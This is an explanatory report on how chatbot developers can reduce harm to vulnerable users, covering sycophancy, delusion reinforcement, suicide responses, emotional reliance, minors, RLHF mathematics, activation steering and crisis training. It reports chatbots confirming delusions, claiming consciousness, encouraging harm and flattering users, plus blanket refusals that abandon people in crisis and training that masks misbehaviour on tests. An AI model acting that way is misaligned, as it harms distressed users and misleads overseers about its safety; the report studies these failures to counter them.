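# How developers can reduce the harm language models do to vulnerable users

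## Who is at risk, what goes wrong, and where a developer can step in

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in writing or speech. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of its input. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used. Others include Anthropic's Claude and services such as Character.AI, which offer invented characters to talk to. People use these products for homework and coding, and also to talk about divorce, panic attacks and grief. Three in ten American adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center survey cited in Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

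Vulnerable users are people whose state or age makes a bad answer more harmful: people in suicidal crisis, people with delusions or mania, people who are badly isolated, and anyone under 18. Lawsuits have put such users in the news, including suits against OpenAI by eight US states, which Levy (2026) reported in October in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. What a developer can do for vulnerable users depends a good deal on whether it can recognize them.

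### Vulnerability comes and goes

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that people are vulnerable to particular things under particular conditions, and that those conditions change. They borrow a phrase for this from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, "layers, not labels". Someone who is fine in January may not be in March, after a diagnosis or a lost job, and a person who is hard to mislead about facts may still be easily drawn into an attachment. A developer who reads the definition above as a fixed list of groups will therefore miss vulnerable people who belong to none of them and restrict members who are in no danger. Xu and colleagues make an exception for children. They worry most that a chatbot will shape what a child expects of relationships, which often leaves no trace in the conversation, so the child's age is often the only warning a developer gets.

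People also hide how unwell they are. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, had kept the depth of her distress from her parents, her best friend and her therapist but had told ChatGPT, Hawaii Public Radio reports. Other users give the chatbot only hints. Mpathic, which builds tests of AI systems with clinicians, tested six major models in role-played conversations about suicide and eating disorders. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. The eating disorder test included cues that looked like ordinary talk of dieting, discipline or fitness.

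Some evidence suggests that chatbots behave worse with the people most vulnerable to harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with vulnerable users and rated the chatbots' replies from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Replies to simulated healthy adults with the same six kinds of intent scored significantly lower. The gap is probably due in part to opportunity, since a healthy adult expresses no delusion for the chatbot to agree with, but harm would arise the same way in real life.

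### Four ways it goes wrong

Several of the failures below stem from sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. For most people, the result is something minor, such as undeserved praise for a business plan.

A user who is losing touch with reality is at risk of delusion reinforcement, in which a model confirms or elaborates a false belief that may be a symptom of illness. Suppose a man writes that the number plates on his street have been spelling out instructions for him, and asks whether the chatbot sees it too. The chatbot replies that he has noticed something most people would miss, and offers to decode tomorrow's plates. The offer is worse than the compliment because it gives him new material for the belief. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found real cases of this in Claude conversations, where the assistant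 endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". A model can also reinforce a delusion without flattery. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. A model that treats this as playful and asks curious questions may strengthen the belief.

A chatbot can respond badly to suicidal thoughts by validating them or by refusing to discuss them. A woman writes that her family would manage better without her. One chatbot replies that it makes sense to feel that way after the year she has had, and asks nothing further. This validates the thought as well as the feeling. Another replies that it cannot discuss the subject, gives a phone number and stops. Giving the number is a crisis referral, which means pointing a user to a helpline, a professional or a trusted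 person. Most developers want their models to make such referrals, but she may not call after being turned away.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. For example, a student might tell a chatbot that he skipped a friend's birthday to stay in and talk to it, and the chatbot might answer that it treasures these evenings and that nobody else understands him as well as it does. Missing the birthday might count as reliance if it became a habit, but enjoying the conversation would not. Researchers disagree about whether compulsive chatbot use should be called an addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive use and sorted it into three types: escape into role-play, a substitute for company, and endless questioning.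 They found complaints familiar from research on other addictions, such as relapse and conflict with the rest of life. Critics of the concept, whom they cite, see too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people. The Reddit entries cannot settle this, because the researchers found them by searching for words like "addiction" and "hooked", but they do show what people who already describe themselves that way complain about.

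Minors can suffer all of these harms, and can also be harmed by answers that would suit an adult. For example, a thirteen-year-old who has just mentioned her homework might ask how to lose weight fast before a swimming gala. The chatbot might give her the strict regime it would give an adult athlete, and add that she need not tell anyone until it works. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude.ai and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI instead began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a mode that switches on when account information or an automatic estimate indicates that the user is under 18. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested it with more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or never, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15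 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none had produced a timely alert.

### What 185 people reported

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the accounts through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. It removed identifying details and passed the responses to King's College London, where the researchers excluded duplicates, blanks and reports with too little detail to use. This left 95 of the 137 first-hand responses and 90 of the 100 second-hand ones. Pairs of raters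 with clinical experience marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled disagreements.

The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. Grandiose beliefs (58 of the 102) were more common than persecutory ones (35), and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47). In 50 of the 102, the chatbot confirmed the person's beliefs, according to the reporter. Only three of the 185 accounts described a chatbot challenging the user's beliefs, although people filling in a form about harm have little reason to mention that. Twenty-one described a chatbot encouraging harm. In 28 of the 95 first-hand accounts, the chatbot claimed to be conscious, and in 20 it claimed a special connection with the user.

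The consequences were often severe. The accounts mention isolation in 105 cases, relationship breakdown in 61, hospital admission in 39 and job loss in 31. Four of the second-hand accounts reported a death by suicide.

Earlier mental illness appears in only 32% of the accounts, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, the share was 55%. The other 43 first-hand accounts had no recorded diagnosis, so a developer that looked only for known patients would have missed those people.

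Morrin and colleagues call their work preliminary signal detection, similar to how drug-safety researchers use early reports of side effects to decide what to investigate. The work doesn't estimate how common these harms are among users, because people filled in the form to report harm and users with no complaints weren't counted. The 55% figure is the share of complaints that involved delusions.

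The study also cannot establish cause, because it has no comparison group and nobody could verify the diagnoses. Companionship was the most common reason for use, and a lonely person who turned to a chatbot for company would give much the same report as someone whom the chatbot had drawn away from friends. The wording of the form may also have affected the results. The version for relatives included a direct question about withdrawal from real-world relationships, and isolation appears in 84% of their accounts, compared with 31% of first-hand ones. The raters agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

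Where the accounts gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in spring 2025 that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which may explain the timing, but so may the general growth in use. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that later models do better in independent tests. Many of the accounts may therefore concern products that no longer exist. One author heads the Human Line Project, and two others have OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

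### How many people this might be

Only developers can see their own traffic, so most estimates of scale come from them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives three estimates, each as a share of users. The right-hand column multiplies each share by a billion weekly users.

| Signs in a given week | Share of active users | Per billion users |
|---|---|---|
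| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and the total lies somewhere between 1.5 million and 3.7 million people a week. ChatGPT has since passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the shares have stayed the same, each figure is now at least a fifth higher, but nobody outside the company knows whether they have.

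These numbers are uncertain, for reasons that OpenAI partly acknowledges. Very rare events are hard to count with an imperfect detector. Suppose that 700,000 people in a billion show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It would add almost a million false cases, and the measured share would be 0.17% instead of 0.07%. Some cases are also missed, because the suicide estimate covers only users with explicit indicators and leaves out people who only hint or say nothing.

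A weekly count also doesn't establish how many people are affected over a year. The yearly number could be many times larger if episodes are short and affect different people each time, or barely larger if the same people return week after week. A sign in a transcript is not a diagnosis, let alone evidence that the chatbot caused anything, because any population of a billion includes a great many people in distress.

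A separate measurement suggests that OpenAI's figures are not wildly wrong. Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, used an automated, privacy-preserving method to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, and about one in 300 showed evidence of severe vulnerability. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because it is a share of conversations and uses a different definition, but both are small percentages of very large totals.

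### How a chatbot gets built, and what a developer can change

1. Pretraining. The developer trains a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice, a nurse's or a cult leader's. At this point the developer can choose or filter the text, which is a blunt tool, because a model that had read nothing about suicide or psychosis would respond badly to both.

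2. Fine-tuning. This is further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using a broad set of ideal responses, which people or existing models have written. A developer can put good answers to distressed users among them, and clinicians working with OpenAI have written ideal responses to prompts about mental health.

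3. The reward model and RLHF. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From their choices the developer trains a reward model, whose job is to give the preferred answer the higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The chatbot drifts towards whatever earns points, and if people prefer to be agreed with, agreement earns points. The remedy is to change the scoring, for instance by asking clinicians to do the comparing or by adding a signal that marks flattery down. The balance between signals matters a lot. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main signal,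 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

4. The system prompt. These are instructions that the developer places before every conversation, such as Anthropic's guidance to Claude on handling sensitive subjects with care. Changing them requires no retraining, so this is the quick fix. When the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and started the full rollback on the Monday; the rollback took about another day.

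5. Classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that scans conversations and flags those of a given kind. On Claude.ai, a flag for possible suicidal thoughts brings up a banner with helplines. Classifiers can do more than that: Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt in mid-conversation, and in a narrow set of cases stopping the reply altogether. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations to safer models. All of this depends on how accurate the flags are.

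6. The app around the model. Age checks, parental controls, break reminders and memory belong here. So does escalation, which means passing a flagged conversation to a safer model, a human reviewer, a relative or the authorities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one version for adults. The user nominates someone in advance. If automated monitoring picks up a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that person, trained staff review the case, and if they agree, the contact receives a short message without any of the chat. Memory can serve safety as well. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces short-lived notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, for cases where neither conversation would look alarming alone.

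Changes to training or to the standing system prompt reach every user, including those who have told nobody how they feel. They also change the chatbot for people who are not at risk. Classifiers and age checks leave most people's conversations alone, but they don't help anyone they fail to identify.

Developers and their critics differ over what to put first. Some would train models not to flatter, because so much of the damage seems to begin with agreement. Others would focus on training models to respond well to users in crisis, who may not have told anyone else. Some would go further and have developers look for signs of danger and bring in other people. Others would limit who may use the product, how long they may use it, or how human it sounds. There is also a case for intervening less, because safeguards can deprive users of privacy, frank answers or company that helps them. Developers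 combine these approaches. In 2026, for example, ChatGPT has retrained replies, crisis referrals, trusted contacts and a separate mode for teenagers.

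## The case for training models not to flatter

OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and was withdrawing it by 28 April. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

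OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, that had each looked like an improvement on its own. The updated model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment and launched it. The company has since called that the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. The user trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like a model that agrees with them.

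Those who would put training first think the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever people's approval guides training, so the remedy belongs in training too. One bad update is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

### From biased ratings to an agreeable model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Their account starts with the raters who compare answers. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. One answer agrees and the other corrects the mistake. A rater may pick the agreeing answer because it feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief.

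Shared belief should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models, though they have not tested this. A thumbs-up button in a chat app collects these ratings, so the man who sees instructions in number plates could use it to rate a reply about his own delusion.

The developer then turns the comparisons into scores. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, makes a rater's choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

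$$P(\text{agreeing answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_0)}}$$

Here $r_1$ is the score of the agreeing answer and $r_0$ the score of the correction. The gap between the scores is 0 if raters split evenly and 1 if they pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time. The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices, so their bias becomes a bias in the scores. Real choices never fit the formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the scores will still favour agreement if the bias is large enough compared with the misfit.

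In the last step, RLHF pushes the chatbot towards high scores, while another term in the objective keeps it close to the starting model. In the ideal outcome of that trade-off, the probability of an answer $y$ becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, meaning how hard the training pushes for reward. $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

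Suppose only two answers are possible, and the starting model agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Agreeing scores 1 and correcting scores 0. At strength 1, the weight of agreeing grows to 0.3 × e, or about 0.82, while the weight of correcting stays at 0.7. The trained model therefore agrees 0.82 / 1.52 of the time, or about 54%. At strength 2, it agrees about 76% of the time. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the extra agreement comes entirely from the greater strength.

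With many possible answers, the general result is a covariance:

$$\text{change in rate of agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

$A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees with the mistake and 0 for one that corrects it, and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Agreement rises if training tends to weight agreeing answers more heavily than correcting ones. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1), or about 0.36. Dividing by 1.52 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

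The equivalent of the product 0.3 × 0.7 is close to zero for a model that rarely agrees with a mistake, so RLHF has little to amplify in such a model. The same training at strength 1 would raise agreement from 1% to less than 3%.

When optimisation is weak, the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. A developer can check this before training. The check becomes unreliable as optimisation gets stronger, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose that all corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4, and the tenth is so bad that it scores −4.6. Agreeing answers then average −0.1, so the check predicts less agreement. But at strength 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 37%, because training drops the terrible answers and favours the other agreeing ones.

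### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The right size for the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average among the corrections. In the two-answer example the penalty comes to 1, equal to the reward gap, at any optimisation strength. It cancels the gap and brings agreement back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all the models that end up no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. That matters because a cruder penalty might also remove some of the good that RLHF does.

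The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 30% remains. The penalty also depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and a model can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by mentioning only the facts that support it. If the detector misses such answers, training against it will reward them.

The developer must also know which beliefs are false. That is easy for the belief about muscle and fat, but if a user writes that her colleagues are plotting against her, the person labelling the data can't tell whether they are. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a signal for agreement when choosing among a model's answers.

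The researchers tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, many about common misconceptions, and added either a wrong guess from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the rest.

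This supports the mechanism but suggests its effect is limited, since the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Some of the measured gap may also come from style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the content. Questions with a known answer also differ greatly from conversations about persecution or a divine mission.

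### Flattery in the fine-tuning examples

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues argue that most of a model's sycophancy is already present before anyone collects preference data. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of their three benchmarks measures sycophancy in personal advice, partly by counting how often a model validates people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.

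| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Across all three benchmarks and all three models, the fine-tuned version's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise late in training was 11.7 points, in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions. It came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But on the benchmark that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, all three base models did worse than their fine-tuned versions. Even so, fine-tuning more than doubled the rate in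 SmolLM3, from 24.5% to 53.4%, after an intermediate stage of training had lowered it.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset evoked a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers. By this measure, fine-tuning examples were about as sycophantic as preference examples, and there were 7 to 43 times more fine-tuning examples. The datasets with the highest scores were full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly reflect cheerfulness.

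Their findings don't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, which is the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. AI models that had already been through preference training wrote a good share of the fine-tuning examples, so the bias may have entered that way. Tests on three small models also can't show how a thumbs-up signal affected ChatGPT.

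The two papers' findings are compatible. RLHF amplifies whatever agreement is already in the model, and the penalty keeps agreement at its pre-RLHF level. If fine-tuning has produced a model that validates people 75% of the time, even a perfect penalty will leave that rate unchanged. Developers therefore need to clean the fine-tuning examples too, and probably first.

### Anthropic's training on relationship advice

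Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy in a widely used product. It reports on about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

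Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total going by its percentages. Spirituality may be more worrying for vulnerable users. Grandiose beliefs and beliefs in a conscious AI were common in the accounts of delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed, and such beliefs could easily come up in a spiritual conversation.

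Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Anthropic therefore collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and built synthetic scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

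Using a model as the grader removes the need for human raters' approval, which Shapira and colleagues identify as the source of the problem, but it relies heavily on the grader's judgment. A grader from the same model family may miss the same things as the model it is grading, especially subtle flattery.

To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as if the new models had written the earlier replies themselves. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and the rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether some texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer after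 pushback, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were fine but pointed to the anxious thoughts the user had described.

It is unknown how much of this improvement came from the new training, because Anthropic changes many things between one model and the next and had no comparison model trained without the relationship scenarios. The test may also have favoured the new models because Anthropic picked conversations where earlier versions had failed. A new model that was no better overall might do better on those conversations and fail on others. The halving is encouraging, but a comparison of two models that differed only in the relationship scenarios would be much stronger evidence. It should also record whether users find the more candid model colder.

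### Steering the model from inside

Some researchers change a model's internal state directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for a sycophantic answer and an independent answer to the same question, subtract the second set from the first, and average the differences over many questions. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it while the model writes tends to make the answer more sycophantic, and subtracting it tends to make the answer less so. This method, called steering, doesn't change the trained weights.

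The direction does not have to come from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-made directions for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate with a direction built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the three roles achieved 68% of that direction's effect in one model and 98% in the other. In a small test of 16 true and false claims, steering towards Skeptic or Judge did not make the second model contrary about facts.

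The effect was modest in Gemma 2, where the researchers could isolate it best. The Skeptic direction lowered the rate of sycophancy by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60%, while random directions had little effect. In Qwen 3, random directions also reduced sycophancy, so part of the 98% may come from disturbing the model in any way. Too strong a push makes a model stop producing coherent text. Under one role, Qwen 3 kept repeating the same few words.

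Steering may also be better at increasing sycophancy than at reducing it. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, steered three Qwen3.5 models. In the smallest, steering towards sycophancy turned 87.7% of the independent answers sycophantic, while steering away from it turned only 57.4% of the sycophantic answers independent. The larger models showed a similar imbalance.

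In a test of just 20 prompts, Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance in two of their models and the reverse in OLMo 3. Their models began with low sycophancy scores on those prompts, so the scores had more room to rise than to fall. This cannot explain Wang and colleagues' result, because they counted the two kinds of answer separately. Developers should therefore not assume that a direction that reliably produces flattery will remove it equally well. Activation capping, a variant that only keeps activations within set limits, is mainly of interest for long conversations.

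Wang and colleagues also used steering during training. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, adding the sycophancy direction throughout training and removing it afterward. The resulting models were less sycophantic than models trained on the same examples without the addition, by as much as 62% in the largest. Adding the opposite direction at modest strength made the models more sycophantic.

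This probably works because training changes the weights only as much as needed to reproduce the examples. If the added activation already makes the sycophantic answer likely, the weights change less, and much of the sycophancy disappears when the activation is no longer added. The method would suit a developer who suspects flattery in the fine-tuning data but can't find and remove all of it. It limits how much new sycophancy the model picks up but doesn't necessarily make the model less sycophantic than it was before fine-tuning. In the largest model, random directions worked as well or better at high strength, and high strength could also degrade the answers.

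Steering can also help improve training data. In another 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including sycophancy. Nearly all of Claude's proposals for sycophancy involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Claude used steering to get cleaner examples of those answers. Because this training changes the model's weights, the deployed model doesn't need steering.

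### Does narrow training carry over?

Developers can build training scenarios for only a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. A model that has learned to maintain its position when a user disagrees with it about a boyfriend's texts may or may not do so with a man who has not slept for two nights and believes he can drive around the clock.

Some of the results are promising. Anthropic trained on relationship scenarios and saw less sycophancy across other kinds of guidance, though there was no comparison model, so the reason is unclear. The best methods from its automated search also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because the largest late rise that Yang and colleagues found came from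 that kind of training.

Training can also improve a model's behaviour on a test without improving it elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic described attempts to stop models from misbehaving when acting as autonomous agents. Training on cases close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Anthropic called this risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on documents about its constitution, stories of AIs behaving admirably and conversations about ethical dilemmas carried over better, though none of this material resembled the tests. The work did not study sycophancy, but it suggests that developers should teach a model why flattery harms people as well as show it examples of candour.

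Wang and colleagues had hoped that a less sycophantic model would also be better at refusing harmful requests, but they mostly did not find this benefit. In their largest model, a 62% cut in sycophancy came with only a 2% relative increase in refusals, and in the smallest model refusals fell. The benefit was clearer when the user pressed the model to comply. In those cases, selected versions of the largest model recovered about 95% of the refusals that ordinary training on sycophantic answers had removed.

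In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written at Anthropic in December 2026, Lindsey warns more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Coming after the relationship work, this warning is a good reason not to treat a lower sycophancy score on everyday advice as evidence that a model is safe for someone with delusions or mania. To claim that it is safe for them, a developer needs to test conversations with delusional and manic users directly and keep those conversations out of the training data.

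## The case for teaching models to respond well in a crisis

A model that never flatters can still handle a crisis badly. It might correct a delusion so curtly that the user closes the app, or answer a mention of suicide with only a phone number. Those who would put crisis training first argue that people in distress already confide in chatbots and will keep doing so whatever developers prefer, so developers should train models to respond well.

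In *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) argue that refusing every conversation about mental health could also do harm, because it abandons the user and wastes a chance to direct them to help. Leibowicz works at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Saltz runs a design research consultancy. They cite an official estimate that more than one in five American adults live with a mental illness, and many cannot get care because of cost, stigma or a shortage of providers. For some people, a chatbot may be the main or only source of support. They accept that chatbots can do serious damage, and they point to evidence that popular ones underestimate suicide risk compared with clinicians.

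The argument applies most clearly to people like Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT what she had kept from her therapist, because relatives and helplines can't respond to something they have never heard. The argument is weaker for having chatbots counsel people who can get help elsewhere, and developers say they don't aim to do that much. Anthropic states in its protocol on suicide risk that it does not intend Claude to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations. OpenAI says its top priority is making sure that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

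### Partial help instead of refusal

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy instead. In August 2025, it added a training method to GPT-5 called safe completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. OpenAI says this may mean giving a partial or high-level answer that leaves out unsafe detail.

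Suppose a man says he is writing a novel and asks for the chapter in which a character kills herself. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess whether he is telling the truth. Complying may give a suicidal person something dangerous, while refusing may turn away a novelist, or a suicidal man who was using the character to talk about himself and might have said more. A safe completion would write about the character's state of mind and the people she leaves behind, omit how she dies, and perhaps ask him how he is finding the work. That answer is acceptable whether or not he is telling the truth, so a wrong guess matters much less.

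Partial answers can fail when the model declines a request but then drifts into the detail around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes a test on illegal drugs in which the model declined to name a dose but then gave specifics about injecting more safely. Some people would defend such replies, since Anthropic grades them strictly and many of them discouraged drug use. Still, in July Anthropic had already found Claude Opus 5's replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A plain refusal avoids this risk, which is one reason developers have found it attractive.

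### How OpenAI trains for a crisis

OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it defines the problem, begins to measure it, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and the product, and then measures again.

The definitions are written guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each one describes the features of a kind of sensitive conversation and what the model should and should not do in it. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form of depression.

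For a user who had not slept for two nights and believed he was invincible, OpenAI wanted a reply that explained the danger of going without sleep and recommended rest before he did anything else. When a guide includes a rule for such cases, the people who write training examples know what to aim for, and graders know what to mark down.

OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, wrote ideal answers, rated answers from different models, analysed them in more detail or advised on the approach. OpenAI then trained the model further and tested it against the same guides. This makes the process consistent, but a mistake in a guide can pass into both the training and the test, and nobody would notice it from the scores.

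### A reply to a user with a delusion

OpenAI published an example of how it wants its models to respond. In the example, a user writes late in a long conversation that a vessel hovered over the house, that planes are targeting them, and that someone is stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. They beg to know how to make it stop.

ChatGPT first thanks the user for saying how they feel and acknowledges that they are scared and under a lot of stress. It then contradicts the user's belief, saying plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It does not dispute what the user saw in the sky, and it acknowledges that the sight may still feel unusual or unexplained.

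ChatGPT next offers grounding exercises, simple tasks meant to bring a panicking person's attention back to their surroundings. These include naming things they can see, touch and hear, breathing slowly, and feeling their feet on the floor. It explains that stress can make ordinary things seem hostile and that this does not make the user "crazy". Then it suggests a mental health professional, a trusted friend or relative, or a doctor, and gives the American crisis line. It ends with a question about which part feels most frightening.

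This reply is far better than offering to decode tomorrow's number plates, but a careful clinician could still object to parts of it. It is long for someone in a panic. It recommends seeing a doctor only if the thoughts keep frightening the user, which may not be cautious enough for someone who believes that outsiders are putting thoughts in their head. ChatGPT also reassures the user that they are "paying very close attention", which a person who feels watched could take as encouragement. Another clinician might think the reply flatly contradicts the user too early and will lose their trust.

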